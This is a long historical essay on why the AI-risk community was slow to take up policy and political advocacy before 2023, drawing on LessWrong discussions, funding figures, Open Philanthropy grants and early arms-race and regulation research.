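Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the following summer, newspapers and heads of government were discussing AI, and someone who had read LessWrong for at least ten years posted there for the first time. The post, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* (2023), asked why nobody had spent 2010 to 2020 preparing media training, writing plain explanations for every audience, and building contacts in government. The writer admitted that this was much easier to see in hindsight.

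Several people attributed the avoidance of politics to the expectation of a sudden takeoff. One said that until the last few years, people commonly expected that someone would build an AI in a metaphorical basement and that a singularity would soon follow. Another recalled that in the early 2000s people thought insight mattered far more than resources, so they imagined a bright individual working at home. The questioner conceded that it makes no sense to concentrate on public policy if the danger comes from a man in a basement, but pointed out that GPT-3, which took enormous computing power to train, appeared in 2020, which still left two or three years unexplained. Someone replied that GPT-3 arrived in the middle of the pandemic, when people were distracted. Another commenter thought the expectation of a sudden takeoff might have played a role but was not the main cause.

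Others said that people in the community actively discouraged outreach. The organiser of AI Safety Info, a volunteer project that answers the public's questions, wrote that the community had few doers, and that its thinkers had little faith in public discussion and sometimes talked the doers out of broad outreach. Another person said that people around MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and LessWrong had more or less resisted attempts to persuade a mass audience, and guessed that they saw such attempts as a waste of effort or a threat to clear thinking.

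The most specific example was a contest in mid-2022 for short, memorable arguments about AI risk. One of its organisers wrote that it was very controversial on LessWrong because it seemed too political, although they had not intended it for political outreach. The organiser thought norms against political content were fair for a research forum but had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to do the kind of advocacy that many members later considered necessary. The organiser also said that nearly all the entries were poor, so the contest itself was no great loss.

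The community also lacked plans. A researcher who had joined an industry lab, partly to advise people making important decisions, had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as more people came round. If they had foreseen how suddenly opinion would change, they would have wanted some "huge asks" ready. In the post *Our current big stupid*, another writer argued that an ordinary person would have thought of a ban early on, but people worried about AI had considered it gauche to ask governments to make dangerous AIs illegal. They were therefore unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive.

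Some commenters defended the community. One thought public communication had gone well since ChatGPT, thanks to twenty years of groundwork, and cited the British government's funding for AI safety. Another had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, where dozens of topics each needed a whole organisation but got perhaps a fifth of one junior person's time. In about 2019 this person suggested doing something about the growing hostility between researchers on AI ethics and researchers on AI safety, but nobody had time. The same commenter guessed, however, that LessWrong's prevailing view in 2019 would have been that the Institute's philosopher Toby Ord was probably wasting his time by talking to the United Nations. This is fairly strong evidence that policy work had low status, because the commenter was arguing that the delay came from a shortage of staff.

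### What the claim predicts

Together, these critics argue that the community's attitudes to politics, its distrust of government and its faith in small teams left it with fewer advocates, worked-out proposals and outside allies before 2023 than its money and numbers would have allowed. Their claim is about how ready the field was, and it does not imply that an earlier campaign would have won. Its predictions can be checked against the record.

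If avoiding politics cost the field years, there should have been people with time to spare who did not consider political work because they thought it useless or beneath them. The questioner of 2023 is a good example. For years this reader stayed out of the discussion of alignment, assuming that top people were working on it and that a layman had nothing valuable to add. A shortage of researchers cannot explain why a layman did no campaigning. But a movement would need many such people, and nobody has counted them.

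If the attitudes delayed the field, people less exposed to them should also have started earlier. A commenter in the 2023 thread who had worked in Washington for about a year and a half said they knew ten to twenty people working on AI policy there fairly well and had met perhaps a hundred, most of whom had begun before 2022. Most of them spent little time on LessWrong. This fits the prediction, but it also shows that the attitudes didn't stop everyone. Those people may have stayed off LessWrong because they had jobs in think tanks.

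The third prediction concerns what happened after 2023. If lack of money and public indifference had been the only obstacles, advocacy should have caught up once both eased. If the culture was also an obstacle, the shortage of advocacy should have lasted longer. Many of the arguments made since 2025 imply that it did.

### The argument that the aversion persists

Critics most often cite the figure that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, calculated it in 2025 from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He sorted people by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff in proportion. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, leaving out civil servants, most professors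 and anyone working on technical alignment.

Some of his choices raised the ratio of researchers to advocates and others lowered it. He excluded the ten people at his own organisation because most of the field's large donors had refused to fund it and he expected the staff to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates gives a ratio of about 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and adding them as researchers gives about 4.0. He estimated that if researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of full-time advocates, the ratio would still be nearly three to one. The ratio is therefore fairly stable, but outsiders cannot easily check the count because he shares the list of names only on request.

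It is much harder to show that three to one is the wrong ratio. He argued by analogy that a building site needs more carpenters than surveyors, and he gave no figures for other political causes. The ratio also doesn't prove that the old attitudes are to blame. Donors may prefer research because a useless paper does no harm while a bad campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue, and American charities can lobby only within legal limits. By this count, though, the field still employed far more people to study policy than to promote it in 2025, two years after AI risk had become a public subject.

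LessWrong itself is a less clear case, because governance was far from a taboo subject there in 2025. In April of that year a user asked *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, and one reader tested the premise by classifying a few dozen recent posts about AI. He judged 34 per cent clearly relevant to governance and another 12 per cent possibly relevant. The user went through the same titles and accepted only 12 to 15 per cent. The reader had included anything that bore on policy, while the user seems to have wanted posts about policy itself.

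In the replies, one commenter thought that rationalist norms practically forbid politically effective speech, because they require people to say true things even when it does harm. That commenter advised anyone doing political outreach to read LessWrong but never to comment there under their real name. Another disagreed, saying that candour often works with politicians, but also described a giant "ugh field" around politics, meaning that people flinch away from the subject without thinking. A third attributed the forum's aversion to selection, since people inclined towards outreach had already left for campaign groups such as PauseAI. If so, the forum can stay averse to politics while the wider movement changes.

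The fullest recent version of the argument is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026), by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank. The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI, and blames the field for not seeking those conversations. The author argues that people gain status from research but not from persuasion, and that donors see a second visit to an institution as redundant once one group has been there, although officials usually need to hear a message several times from different people. The author agrees with the old slogan that politics is the mind-killer, "but only because smart people disengage from it."

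The author's best data come from a United Nations consultation on AI governance. Of 1,534 written submissions, one mentioned "takeover" and fewer than 1 per cent referred explicitly to existential risk, though a commenter found that about 7 per cent raised the broader worry of losing control of AI. Most of the organisations that made submissions had never belonged to the AI-risk community, so the figures are weak evidence about its aversion to politics, but they do show that it has few allies.

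The author is open about having an interest, since the think tank does the work that the post wants donors to fund. The same was true of the man who counted the advocates, and of the campaigners who replied on LessWrong in 2025. Their experience gives them evidence that outsiders lack, but also a reason to blame shortages on culture and donors before asking whether their own methods work. Grace worked for a research group, and the 2023 commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute was defending the community, so neither had that reason. When someone proposed on LessWrong in 2022 that more people should try to buy time instead of doing technical research, the prevailing answer was that outreach backfires when people do it badly and that they would do it badly. The author concedes that this answer was probably reasonable on the evidence of the time.

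The post also describes a newer habit among people who have already gone into politics, which is to avoid naming the risks that worry them. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for international limits on AI, drafted a joint submission to another international consultation. It referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but named none of them, because the drafters feared that officials who disagreed about a particular danger would stop reading. CeSIA argued for naming the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own text. Yet CeSIA had removed the page about risks from its own website, because somebody had persuaded the staff that the organisation would look more respectable without it.

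## The case that the delay was reasonable or had other causes

A community can be late to start policy work because it lacks people, ideas or an audience, regardless of its attitude to politics. Participants and sympathetic observers have defended the early AI-risk community on five main grounds. Some of these grounds conflict, and some people who relied on one would have rejected another.

### Too few people

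Until 2022 hardly anyone worked on alignment, and most of those who did were computer scientists. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a researcher at an industry lab listed the members who had a talent for public work and asked what each could have done better. Jason Matheny helped write the US government's AI strategy in 2016, Robert Miles had made YouTube videos since 2017, and Kelsey Piper had written for the news site Vox since 2018. The researcher saw no point in asking technical people without that talent to draw up a media plan, and the person who started the discussion agreed.

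The same reasoning counts against MIRI's turn to policy in 2024. People hired for their mathematics will probably be less useful as campaigners, and they will have less time for alignment research. But the size of that loss depends on what their research was achieving, and MIRI had already said in 2020 that its main research push had largely failed.

Placing people in government would have been harder for the early AI-risk community than it was for the Federalist Society, which a few conservative law students founded in 1982 and which later supplied Republican presidents with judges. The questioner of 2023 took the Society as a model, and thought that twenty years was long enough to train a generation of people and place them in key policy jobs, and that this would have been much easier than training alignment researchers. But the students could draw on thousands of lawyers who already agreed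 with them, and the president of the day wanted to appoint such people. A recruiter for the Singularity Institute in 2005 would first have had to convince each candidate that AI was dangerous.

Outsiders such as the questioner also overestimated how many people were already at work. Another writer made the same mistake before finding, on a closer look, that far fewer people worked on alignment than it appeared (*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, 2023). If potential volunteers thought no more people were needed, the shortage was partly due to a failure to ask for help.

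In 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a critical history of the field, and one reader summed up his view as saying that people do the wrong thing because they underestimate their own power. A reply, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), defends the community by arguing that it may have had too little power. If winning a fight inside a company takes half its staff and only 5 per cent are on the right side, it is sensible to recruit and wait. The percentages are invented, but the argument fairly excuses people for not starting fights they would lose. It also implies that they should have begun recruiting early.

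### No policy worth asking for

Some people stayed out of politics because they did not know what policies to ask for. One commenter on *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a LessWrong dialogue between the users habryka and OliviaJ, recalled being pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, mainly because "I wasn't aware of any policies that seemed like they helped." Effective altruists were then taking government jobs in the hope of gaining influence, and the commenter disliked that many did not seem to admit to themselves that they had no policy to carry out. The commenter was less bothered by people who said openly that they were doing the first half of a two-part plan and would work out the second half later.

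Such a policy was hard to find. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog compared the job to organising nuclear safety before nuclear physics existed. The organiser would not know that uranium can make a bomb, or what a critical mass is, only that physicists were excited about the atom and that Einstein thought it might release a dangerous amount of energy. A law against dangerous AI had to define which programs were dangerous, and in 2022 nobody could say whether the successor to GPT-3 would be one. Others pointed out that a ban would have to stop every project that could succeed, that companies would look for ways around it, and that governments would not trust each other's word about software, which they could check only by very intrusive inspections.

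Governments were not ready to help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Spicy takes about AI policy* (2022) that they were so far behind the technology that they did not know how to regulate it, and he was not sure they could. He thought that most people in AI policy were not very interested in how the technology worked, and that many company policy teams existed mainly to protect the brand. Alexander reported the same year that when he asked people in the field what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be secret.

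This defence is strong for the early years and gets weaker with time. Hibbard's 2003 draft had already shown how to avoid defining intelligence, by limiting computing power instead. Nobody could know then that progress would depend on enormous computers, so the limit was a guess. It was a much better guess by the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The commenter was therefore pessimistic during the years when the best candidate for a policy was becoming clear.

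It was also not hard to think of candidate policies. Alexander listed several in one 2022 essay. Governments could let only the biggest companies research human-level AI, and make them go slowly. They could give people rights over the data that companies use to train models. Standards bodies could write safety standards that other countries might then adopt, as has happened with cryptography. Each would have needed years of work before anyone could put it to a legislature, which is a reason to start the work.

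The commenter later attributed part of the pessimism to trusting Yudkowsky. They had spent years helping to recruit for a secret research programme, apparently MIRI's, without knowing whether the research was good, because they took their cues from someone who took hers from Yudkowsky. After 2023 they decided to treat his claims about how the world works as hypotheses unless he backed them with a clear model. So at least one person's belief that "nobody has a good policy" came partly from Yudkowsky, who had distrusted regulation since 2001.

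Some outsiders think the problem remains. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in Palladium, grants the campaigners their premises but still calls their political strategy hopelessly confused. It argues that they assume slower companies will be more careful, which nothing guarantees. The article is right that a delay does not make anyone careful, and the extra time helps only if careful people use it.

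### The risks of early publicity

Warnings about AI had already helped bring about the leading AI companies before 2023, and many of the people who gave those warnings regret the result. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an August 2022 essay also known as *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander pointed out that people worried about AI safety had started these companies for safety reasons. Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others then founded OpenAI so that AI would not destroy the world, which Alexander thought had probably started a race with DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic as a more careful alternative, and rationalists and effective altruists provided most of its first large funding round.

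The commenter who had been pessimistic about policy made a similar list of the movement's achievements, which included certainly OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps DeepMind, and the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The commenter could not tell whether their overall effect was good or bad. Another participant had expected that telling people about the danger would help safety more than it helped those building AI, but in retrospect was not sure that it had. Anyone who had come to doubt this by 2016 had a good reason to be quiet.

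But the warnings that led to the companies went to scientists, founders and investors, who could respond by building AI, and were not requests for a law. A campaign aimed at legislators would have reached people who could pass laws, although governments can also decide to build AI. In 2024, American advisers recommended a Manhattan Project for AI, and a senator who heard in 2012 that the first superintelligence would control the future might have reached the same conclusion.

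ChatGPT seems to have done the most to spread the AI race. In a comment on Akash's early 2023 post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one reader noted that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into the field. The previous week, Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, had told a Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat the United States. The commenter blamed the AI-safety community for the race because it had produced the leading companies, and nobody in the discussion blamed lobbyists.

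The other danger was that AI would become one party's issue, as climate change has in the United States. Alexander does not discuss this danger in his essay, but the coalition he imagined for slowing AI research spanned left and right, including campaigners for fair algorithms, conservatives who dislike technology, trade unions and civil libertarians. One effective altruist had expected politics to make AI laws harder to pass, but said in late 2023 that AI had turned out to be a surprising exception, probably because most voters like the idea of regulating it. That was after less than a year of public attention, too soon to be sure. It also doesn't show what would have happened ten years earlier, when the subject had fewer supporters in either party.

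Publicity also has a drawback for the campaigners themselves. A reviewer who had read Grace's essay on slowing down AI in draft called it among the most important posts of 2022. The reviewer thought that most of its arguments were good, and that around the time it appeared many people, including the reviewer, had taken up slowing AI as a goal. But the efforts that followed seemed more rhetorical than the essay, and often violated standards the reviewer cared about. According to the reviewer, most of the arguments that won support were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation or damage to romance. Anyone who accepts those as grounds for stopping AI, the reviewer said, should oppose a large share of all technology, even though technology has done more than anything else to make humanity better off. The reviewer thought an alliance with people who make such arguments was probably still right,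 but that it was difficult to join one without coming to share its members' beliefs.

This worry has outlasted the taboo on politics. In the LessWrong post *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, a writer who had recently donated to the campaign of Alex Bores, a New York politician, tried to design a powerful political bloc that would tell the truth. The writer feared that the obvious ways to build one would destroy what was good about the rationalists' intellectual life. Such people accept that politics is necessary but still expect it to damage them, much as Yudkowsky did in 2007. Their answer is to design the campaign more carefully, which anyone who shared the worry in 2012 could also have done.

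### Good relations with the AI companies

Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmentalists as one happy "fossil fuel community" that went to the same parties. Greenpeace would work on fossil fuel safety and Exxon on fossil fuel capabilities, meaning making the product more powerful. He thought AI was like this and that readers were right to find it strange, but he went on to explain why most people in AI safety did not want to change it.

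Alexander argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook, whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about AI irresponsible. Alexander asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He added that a law binding every American company would still not stop China, which might get there in 2048.

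He admitted that the dates were made up, and that with 2030 and 2060 the answer might be different. To illustrate the trade-off with figures that are also made up, suppose that a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points compared with a careless one, and that each extra year of safety research lowers it by two. Giving the lead to the careless company is then worth it only if it delays superintelligence by more than five years. A thirty-year delay would justify that choice, but a four-year delay would not. The argument therefore depends on how long a delay a campaign could win, which nobody had tried to estimate.

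Alexander also listed what the alliance provided. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work and had access to the newest models. They were listening to proposals for a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and might help draft regulation. Most future safety researchers were still students or academics who liked AI research, and he thought that if the movement declared war on their field, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He found the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim" by comparison. He gave ground only on China, after he told policy people that an agreement sounded really hard and they asked whether it was harder than alignment.

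AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, adds that safety researchers and the people building AI both believe humanity's long-term goal should be a technological utopia. Environmentalists and oil companies share no such goal. Some of the goodwill between safety researchers and AI builders therefore probably came from this shared belief, and would have existed even if friendliness had been a poor strategy.

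Critics answer that the alliance helped the companies more than it restrained them. Ngo describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how alignment researchers took a leading part in advancing AI over the past decade, helping the three leading companies push towards human-level AI in the name of safety. As a result, the distinction between safety and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. If he is right, the access that Alexander valued also let the companies get useful work out of people who feared them.

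The record of influence from inside is not good either. The 2026 reply to Ngo, which defends the community on other points, reviews the fights over control and safety at OpenAI and counts only two wins for the safety side. One was over the plan to turn OpenAI into an ordinary for-profit company. The non-profit kept special authority over safety and security after sustained pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates, advocacy groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This was a political win, achieved mostly by people outside the company. In 2026, Anthropic also retreated from its commitment not to release dangerous models.

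Alexander was right that the careful companies never had much of a lead, a point his critics tend to skip. According to the same reply, a model that Meta gave away in July 2024 was one point behind Anthropic's best on a common index of ability, and a year later Musk's xAI drew level with one of OpenAI's strongest models. Shaming only the friendly companies would have put others in front within months. A law that bound all of them would not have had this effect inside the United States, so the argument is much stronger against boycotts and protests than against lobbying. Some people still prefer the companies to the state. A commenter under *We can prevent progress* compared Anthropic's recent conduct with the American government's and did not wish that the government had more control.

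### Regulation that would come anyway

In late 2023 an effective altruist argued that the community had always assumed an "inattentive humanity", which would ignore the danger until too late. That year's events seemed to refute this. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, all before AI had done much harm or had much effect on the economy. Judging by the timing, the writer thought impressive language models had caused this more than any push from effective altruists. If so, a campaign in 2012 would have spent years obtaining the political response that ChatGPT brought about in months.

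The writer traced the old assumption to the expectation of a sudden takeoff, which Yudkowsky had described in a 2011 debate with Hanson as "a brain in a box in a basement". In that scenario, governments would have nothing to react to until the end. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event after which everyone knows it is time to act and can say so without embarrassment. If AI instead improves over years, people can see what it does, become frightened and demand rules, as they have with other technologies. The writer put the chance that American law would include sensible tests for deceptive AI before 2035 at 60 to 90 per cent.

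Since rules were coming, the writer wanted effective altruists to help make them good. As a warning, the writer cited a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks, even to make a lawful copy. Some people think the law discouraged cryptography research. Yudkowsky had feared something similar in 2001, but the writer thought the solution was expert advice.

The argument is an awkward defence of the delay because it contradicts what the people who delayed mostly believed. They stayed out of politics because they thought governments would never respond in time, and the late-2023 writer says they were wrong. The argument can show that their mistake did little harm, but not that they had a good reason for it. It also conflicts with the defence that the 2023 response was due to twenty years of groundwork by rationalists and effective altruists. If that groundwork mattered,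 more of it aimed at governments might have mattered too.

Early work seems to have been less useful than well-timed work. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the scientists' statement on extinction, finished one paper for a general audience and held it for months until OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought another of his papers had come out about a year too soon. Yet at least one person saw the change coming in time to prepare, because Hendrycks had cut back his technical research in 2022, before ChatGPT, to write for the public. He expected language models to gain enough general knowledge to make Google fear for its search engine, and he had noticed at a rich person's party how anxious well-connected guests were becoming. Another commenter in the 2023 discussion complained that rationalists do not do scenario analysis, which would have meant planning for several futures,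 including one with sudden public interest.

The regulation that came was also more limited than the late-2023 writer expected. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. By mid-2026, according to the reply to Ngo, the only binding American rules were a California law, SB 53, and ad hoc steps by the federal government. SB 53 required a company such as xAI to follow a safety plan it wrote itself. The public may have been ready to accept rules before anyone was ready to write them. If so, drafting rules earlier would have been useful even if campaigning earlier was not.

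### What the defence predicts

The critics and the defenders both expect little advocacy before 2023, so finding little doesn't show which side is right. But the defenders' account leads to some predictions that the critics' does not.

If a shortage of people was what limited policy work, the few with political skill should have been in governments, universities and the press well before 2023, and policy work should have grown about as fast as the whole field. The critics would expect policy work to lag behind technical research even when there was money for both.

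If the delay came from the lack of a receptive audience, officials should mostly have ignored early approaches, even skilful ones. Similar requests should have succeeded soon after ChatGPT's release, whether or not anyone had prepared for them earlier. Governments with hardly any AI-risk advocates near them should also have begun to act at about the same time as Washington and London. The critics would expect early contacts and drafts to have helped later, and places with more preparation to have gone further.

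If the defence is right, we would expect people who moved into policy after 2022 to mainly credit new evidence, such as better models, worried voters or a proposal they could support. If the old attitudes had been holding them back, some would say they had dismissed politics without thinking about it. The commenter who was pessimistic from 2018 to 2021 gave both kinds of answer.

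## What policy work was done before 2023

The publications, funding and campaigns from 2009 to 2022 partly support both the critics and the defenders. Policy research began early, lost ground to technical work after 2014 and received a lot of money from 2019, but hardly anyone asked a government to restrict superhuman AI.

### Research on arms races and regulation

The Singularity Institute was doing policy research in 2009, the year LessWrong opened. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009), by a researcher who worked for the Institute, addressed the question that had divided Hibbard and Yudkowsky. Several authors wanted regulation to slow AI down so that people would have time to make it safe. Believers in the Singularity replied that competition between countries would defeat such rules, and sometimes cited the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far the nuclear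 comparison holds.

He gave a fuller answer two years later with Stuart Armstrong. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from treaties on nuclear weapons. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years, but a lead of a few months in AI might matter more, because a country whose research had sped up enormously could be many generations of technology ahead before its rivals caught up. Shulman and Armstrong also thought building AI was more dangerous than building the bomb. Manhattan Project physicists had calculated that a test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, whereas many scholars thought the chance of an accidental catastrophe with AI was far from negligible.

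But such a treaty would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials and large plants, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both very closely. A country that cheated successfully might also become strong enough to ignore any punishment. Shulman and Armstrong thought a complete ban would require strong evidence of very high risks in the near term. They were more hopeful about agreements to avoid a race, share the benefits and develop AI under control, and suggested that early AI systems might help to enforce them. This position, which came from Yudkowsky's own institute, was much more open to treaties than his had been in 2001.

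*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, modeled the AI race mathematically. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its AI is harmless with a probability equal to its safety level. A team values its own harmless AI at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, so e measures the enmity between teams.

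Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one leads by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the chance of avoiding disaster, the other team can narrowly overtake it by cutting its own safety to s − d. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The other team does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader cannot choose more safety than that and stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2, and disaster follows four times in five. If e falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8. Extra teams can also raise the danger. Surprisingly, so can information, because teams that know they are level have no lead that would let them be safer. Governments can affect both the number of teams and the enmity between them, though the model does not show how.

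The most direct endorsement of regulation in these years came from Kaj Sotala, a former MIRI researcher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2014), they surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. They listed regulation first among the most promising medium-term options. The others were merging people with machines, confining an AI, building one that only answers questions, and giving it weaknesses that its makers could exploit.

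"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, noted that regulation seemed unlikely soon because most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat, and that rules would do little good if the people bound by them thought them pointless. But it also noted that countries had regulated many technologies internationally, and it described an arms race as one of the worst possible outcomes. The most detailed proposal it covered was the lawyer Grant Wilson's plan for a treaty that would require states to regulate research, or temporarily prohibit it, once a body of experts agreed that it raised a reasonable level of concern. The survey also included a suggestion by Goertzel and a colleague that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone.

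According to the announcement on LessWrong, a great many of the forum's users had commented on earlier drafts of the survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. So despite the site's taboo on politics, its users were willing to read a long review of AI regulation and improve it.

In 2015 MIRI looked for historical precedents for reducing risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 67-page study by Katja Grace of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. She interviewed two of its organisers, Paul Berg and David Baltimore. That November, Bensinger's *New report* (2015) announced her 72-page study of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who foresaw nuclear weapons years before anyone built one. In both cases Grace wanted to check whether the familiar story of scientists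 reducing a risk was true and held lessons for AI. Szilárd's life offers an uncomfortable lesson, because the letter he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign in 1939, warning President Roosevelt about the bomb, helped to start the Manhattan Project.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn at Oxford considered what policy should aim for if superintelligence were on its way. They tried to stay neutral between ideologies by discussing whether superintelligence should lead readers to give values such as economic equality more or less weight than they already did. They thought that avoiding failures of global coordination, such as a race in which developers neglect safety, deserved more weight than usual. One way to avoid them was to favour a path that gave some actor enough of an advantage to stabilise the world, which is close to a pivotal act. They left concrete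 policies to later work.

Nearly all of this research came from MIRI, its former staff or Oxford philosophers who worked with them, so the rule against arguing about politics did not stop people at the centre of the community from studying policy. But the work was abstract, and none of these authors drafted a rule as specific as the one Hibbard wrote in three days in 2003.

### Why MIRI moved from strategy to mathematics

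At an October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy recorded, Muehlhauser explained why he had decided at the beginning of that year that MIRI should concentrate on technical research. He did so partly because he thought nobody else would do it. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build Friendly AI. Academics were more receptive to technical work, and it attracted more intelligent people, whom he hoped to interest in strategy afterwards. To encourage this, he was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Other groups, including Oxford's, were by then doing the strategy research that had occupied MIRI for much of its history.

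None of these reasons is a dislike of politics, and leaving a subject to people already working on it is sensible. But the reasons steered the Institute's recruiting towards mathematicians, whom it ranked by how well they could prove theorems. Someone who wanted to build contacts in government would have looked for different people. Muehlhauser later ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, so he was still interested in policy after the change.

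### Money and staff

The best figures for the mid-2010s come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar's guest post for AI Impacts. It adds up the budgets of organisations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligence, which totalled $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work, which was split about evenly between strategy and technical research. Total spending doubled in 2016, but strategy budgets grew by only about 20 per cent, so strategy's share of the money fell by about two fifths.

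Very few people worked on either technical safety or strategy. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. Strategy had one large centre, at Oxford, and some much smaller groups, including Dafoe's at Yale, whose members mostly worked for little or no pay. Technical spending grew partly because researchers who moved from charities to DeepMind or OpenAI were paid far more there. Farquhar also left out people working on near-term AI policy, and called his industry figures very rough. These problems probably make the gap look larger than it was, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

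Farquhar thought that non-technical work had fallen behind because nobody had a clear way to train people for it, and he suggested setting up a master's or doctoral course. He said few projects concentrated on outreach because organisations were "stepping carefully" for fear of framing the issue in an unhelpful way. This supports the defenders' claim that people kept quiet for tactical reasons. But he thought it might be worth filling the gap in the next year or two, which suggests that some insiders already considered the caution excessive.

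Some donors' advisers saw no need for more political work. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, a guide to charities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, concentrated on published papers, partly because they were easier to measure than outreach. The reviewer also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work, "not popular/political work". The reviewer thought civil servants generally decide policy on technical subjects, so public opinion matters less there than on issues voters feel strongly about. This advice to donors is the clearest example of the judgement against political work that critics complain about. But it was one reviewer's judgement, and many political scientists would recognise the theory of policymaking behind it.

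Open Philanthropy, the main funder, did fund AI governance work. In late 2020, its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* listed every grant it had made at least partly for that purpose, with a guess at how much of each grant had gone to governance.

| Year | Grants listed | Grants more than 90 per cent for governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
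| 2019 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 |

The single grant in the last column for 2016 paid for work by Robin Hanson. The 2019 grant was by far the largest. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre under Jason Matheny. That is $11 million a year, more than Farquhar had forecast for the entire field in 2017. The full grant was nearly four times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI altogether by June 2022, so the community's chief funder did not deprive policy research of money after 2019. Open Philanthropy later awarded $2,537,600 over two years to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the successor to Dafoe's Oxford group, to pay for research and train newcomers to the field.

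If the Georgetown grant for CSET counts as governance funding, that funding rose most steeply in 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a statistical history of the field on LessWrong, gives the more common account, describing an explosion after ChatGPT. It lists $0.4 million for 2018 and $18.4 million for 2023, and governance funding did grow quickly after ChatGPT.

CSET's analysts wrote more about national security and China than about AI escaping human control. In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, who had moved there from Oxford, recommended that the United States and its allies keep China dependent on imported advanced chips by restricting exports of the machines that make them. The American government imposed controls on both chips and chip-making machines in October 2022, about eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Matheny had by then worked in the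 White House, but officials had their own reasons for the policy, so it is uncertain how much CSET influenced it. Still, the episode counts against the claim that Washington would have ignored any early approach, because officials listened to advice about computing power when it addressed their existing worry about China.

### Why the largest funder did not pay for a campaign

Almost all the Open Philanthropy money went to universities and research institutes, with a few exceptions such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Muehlhauser explained why in the 2020 post. He did not know whether stricter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or raise it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same argument against bans in 2001, but Muehlhauser treated it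 as an open question.

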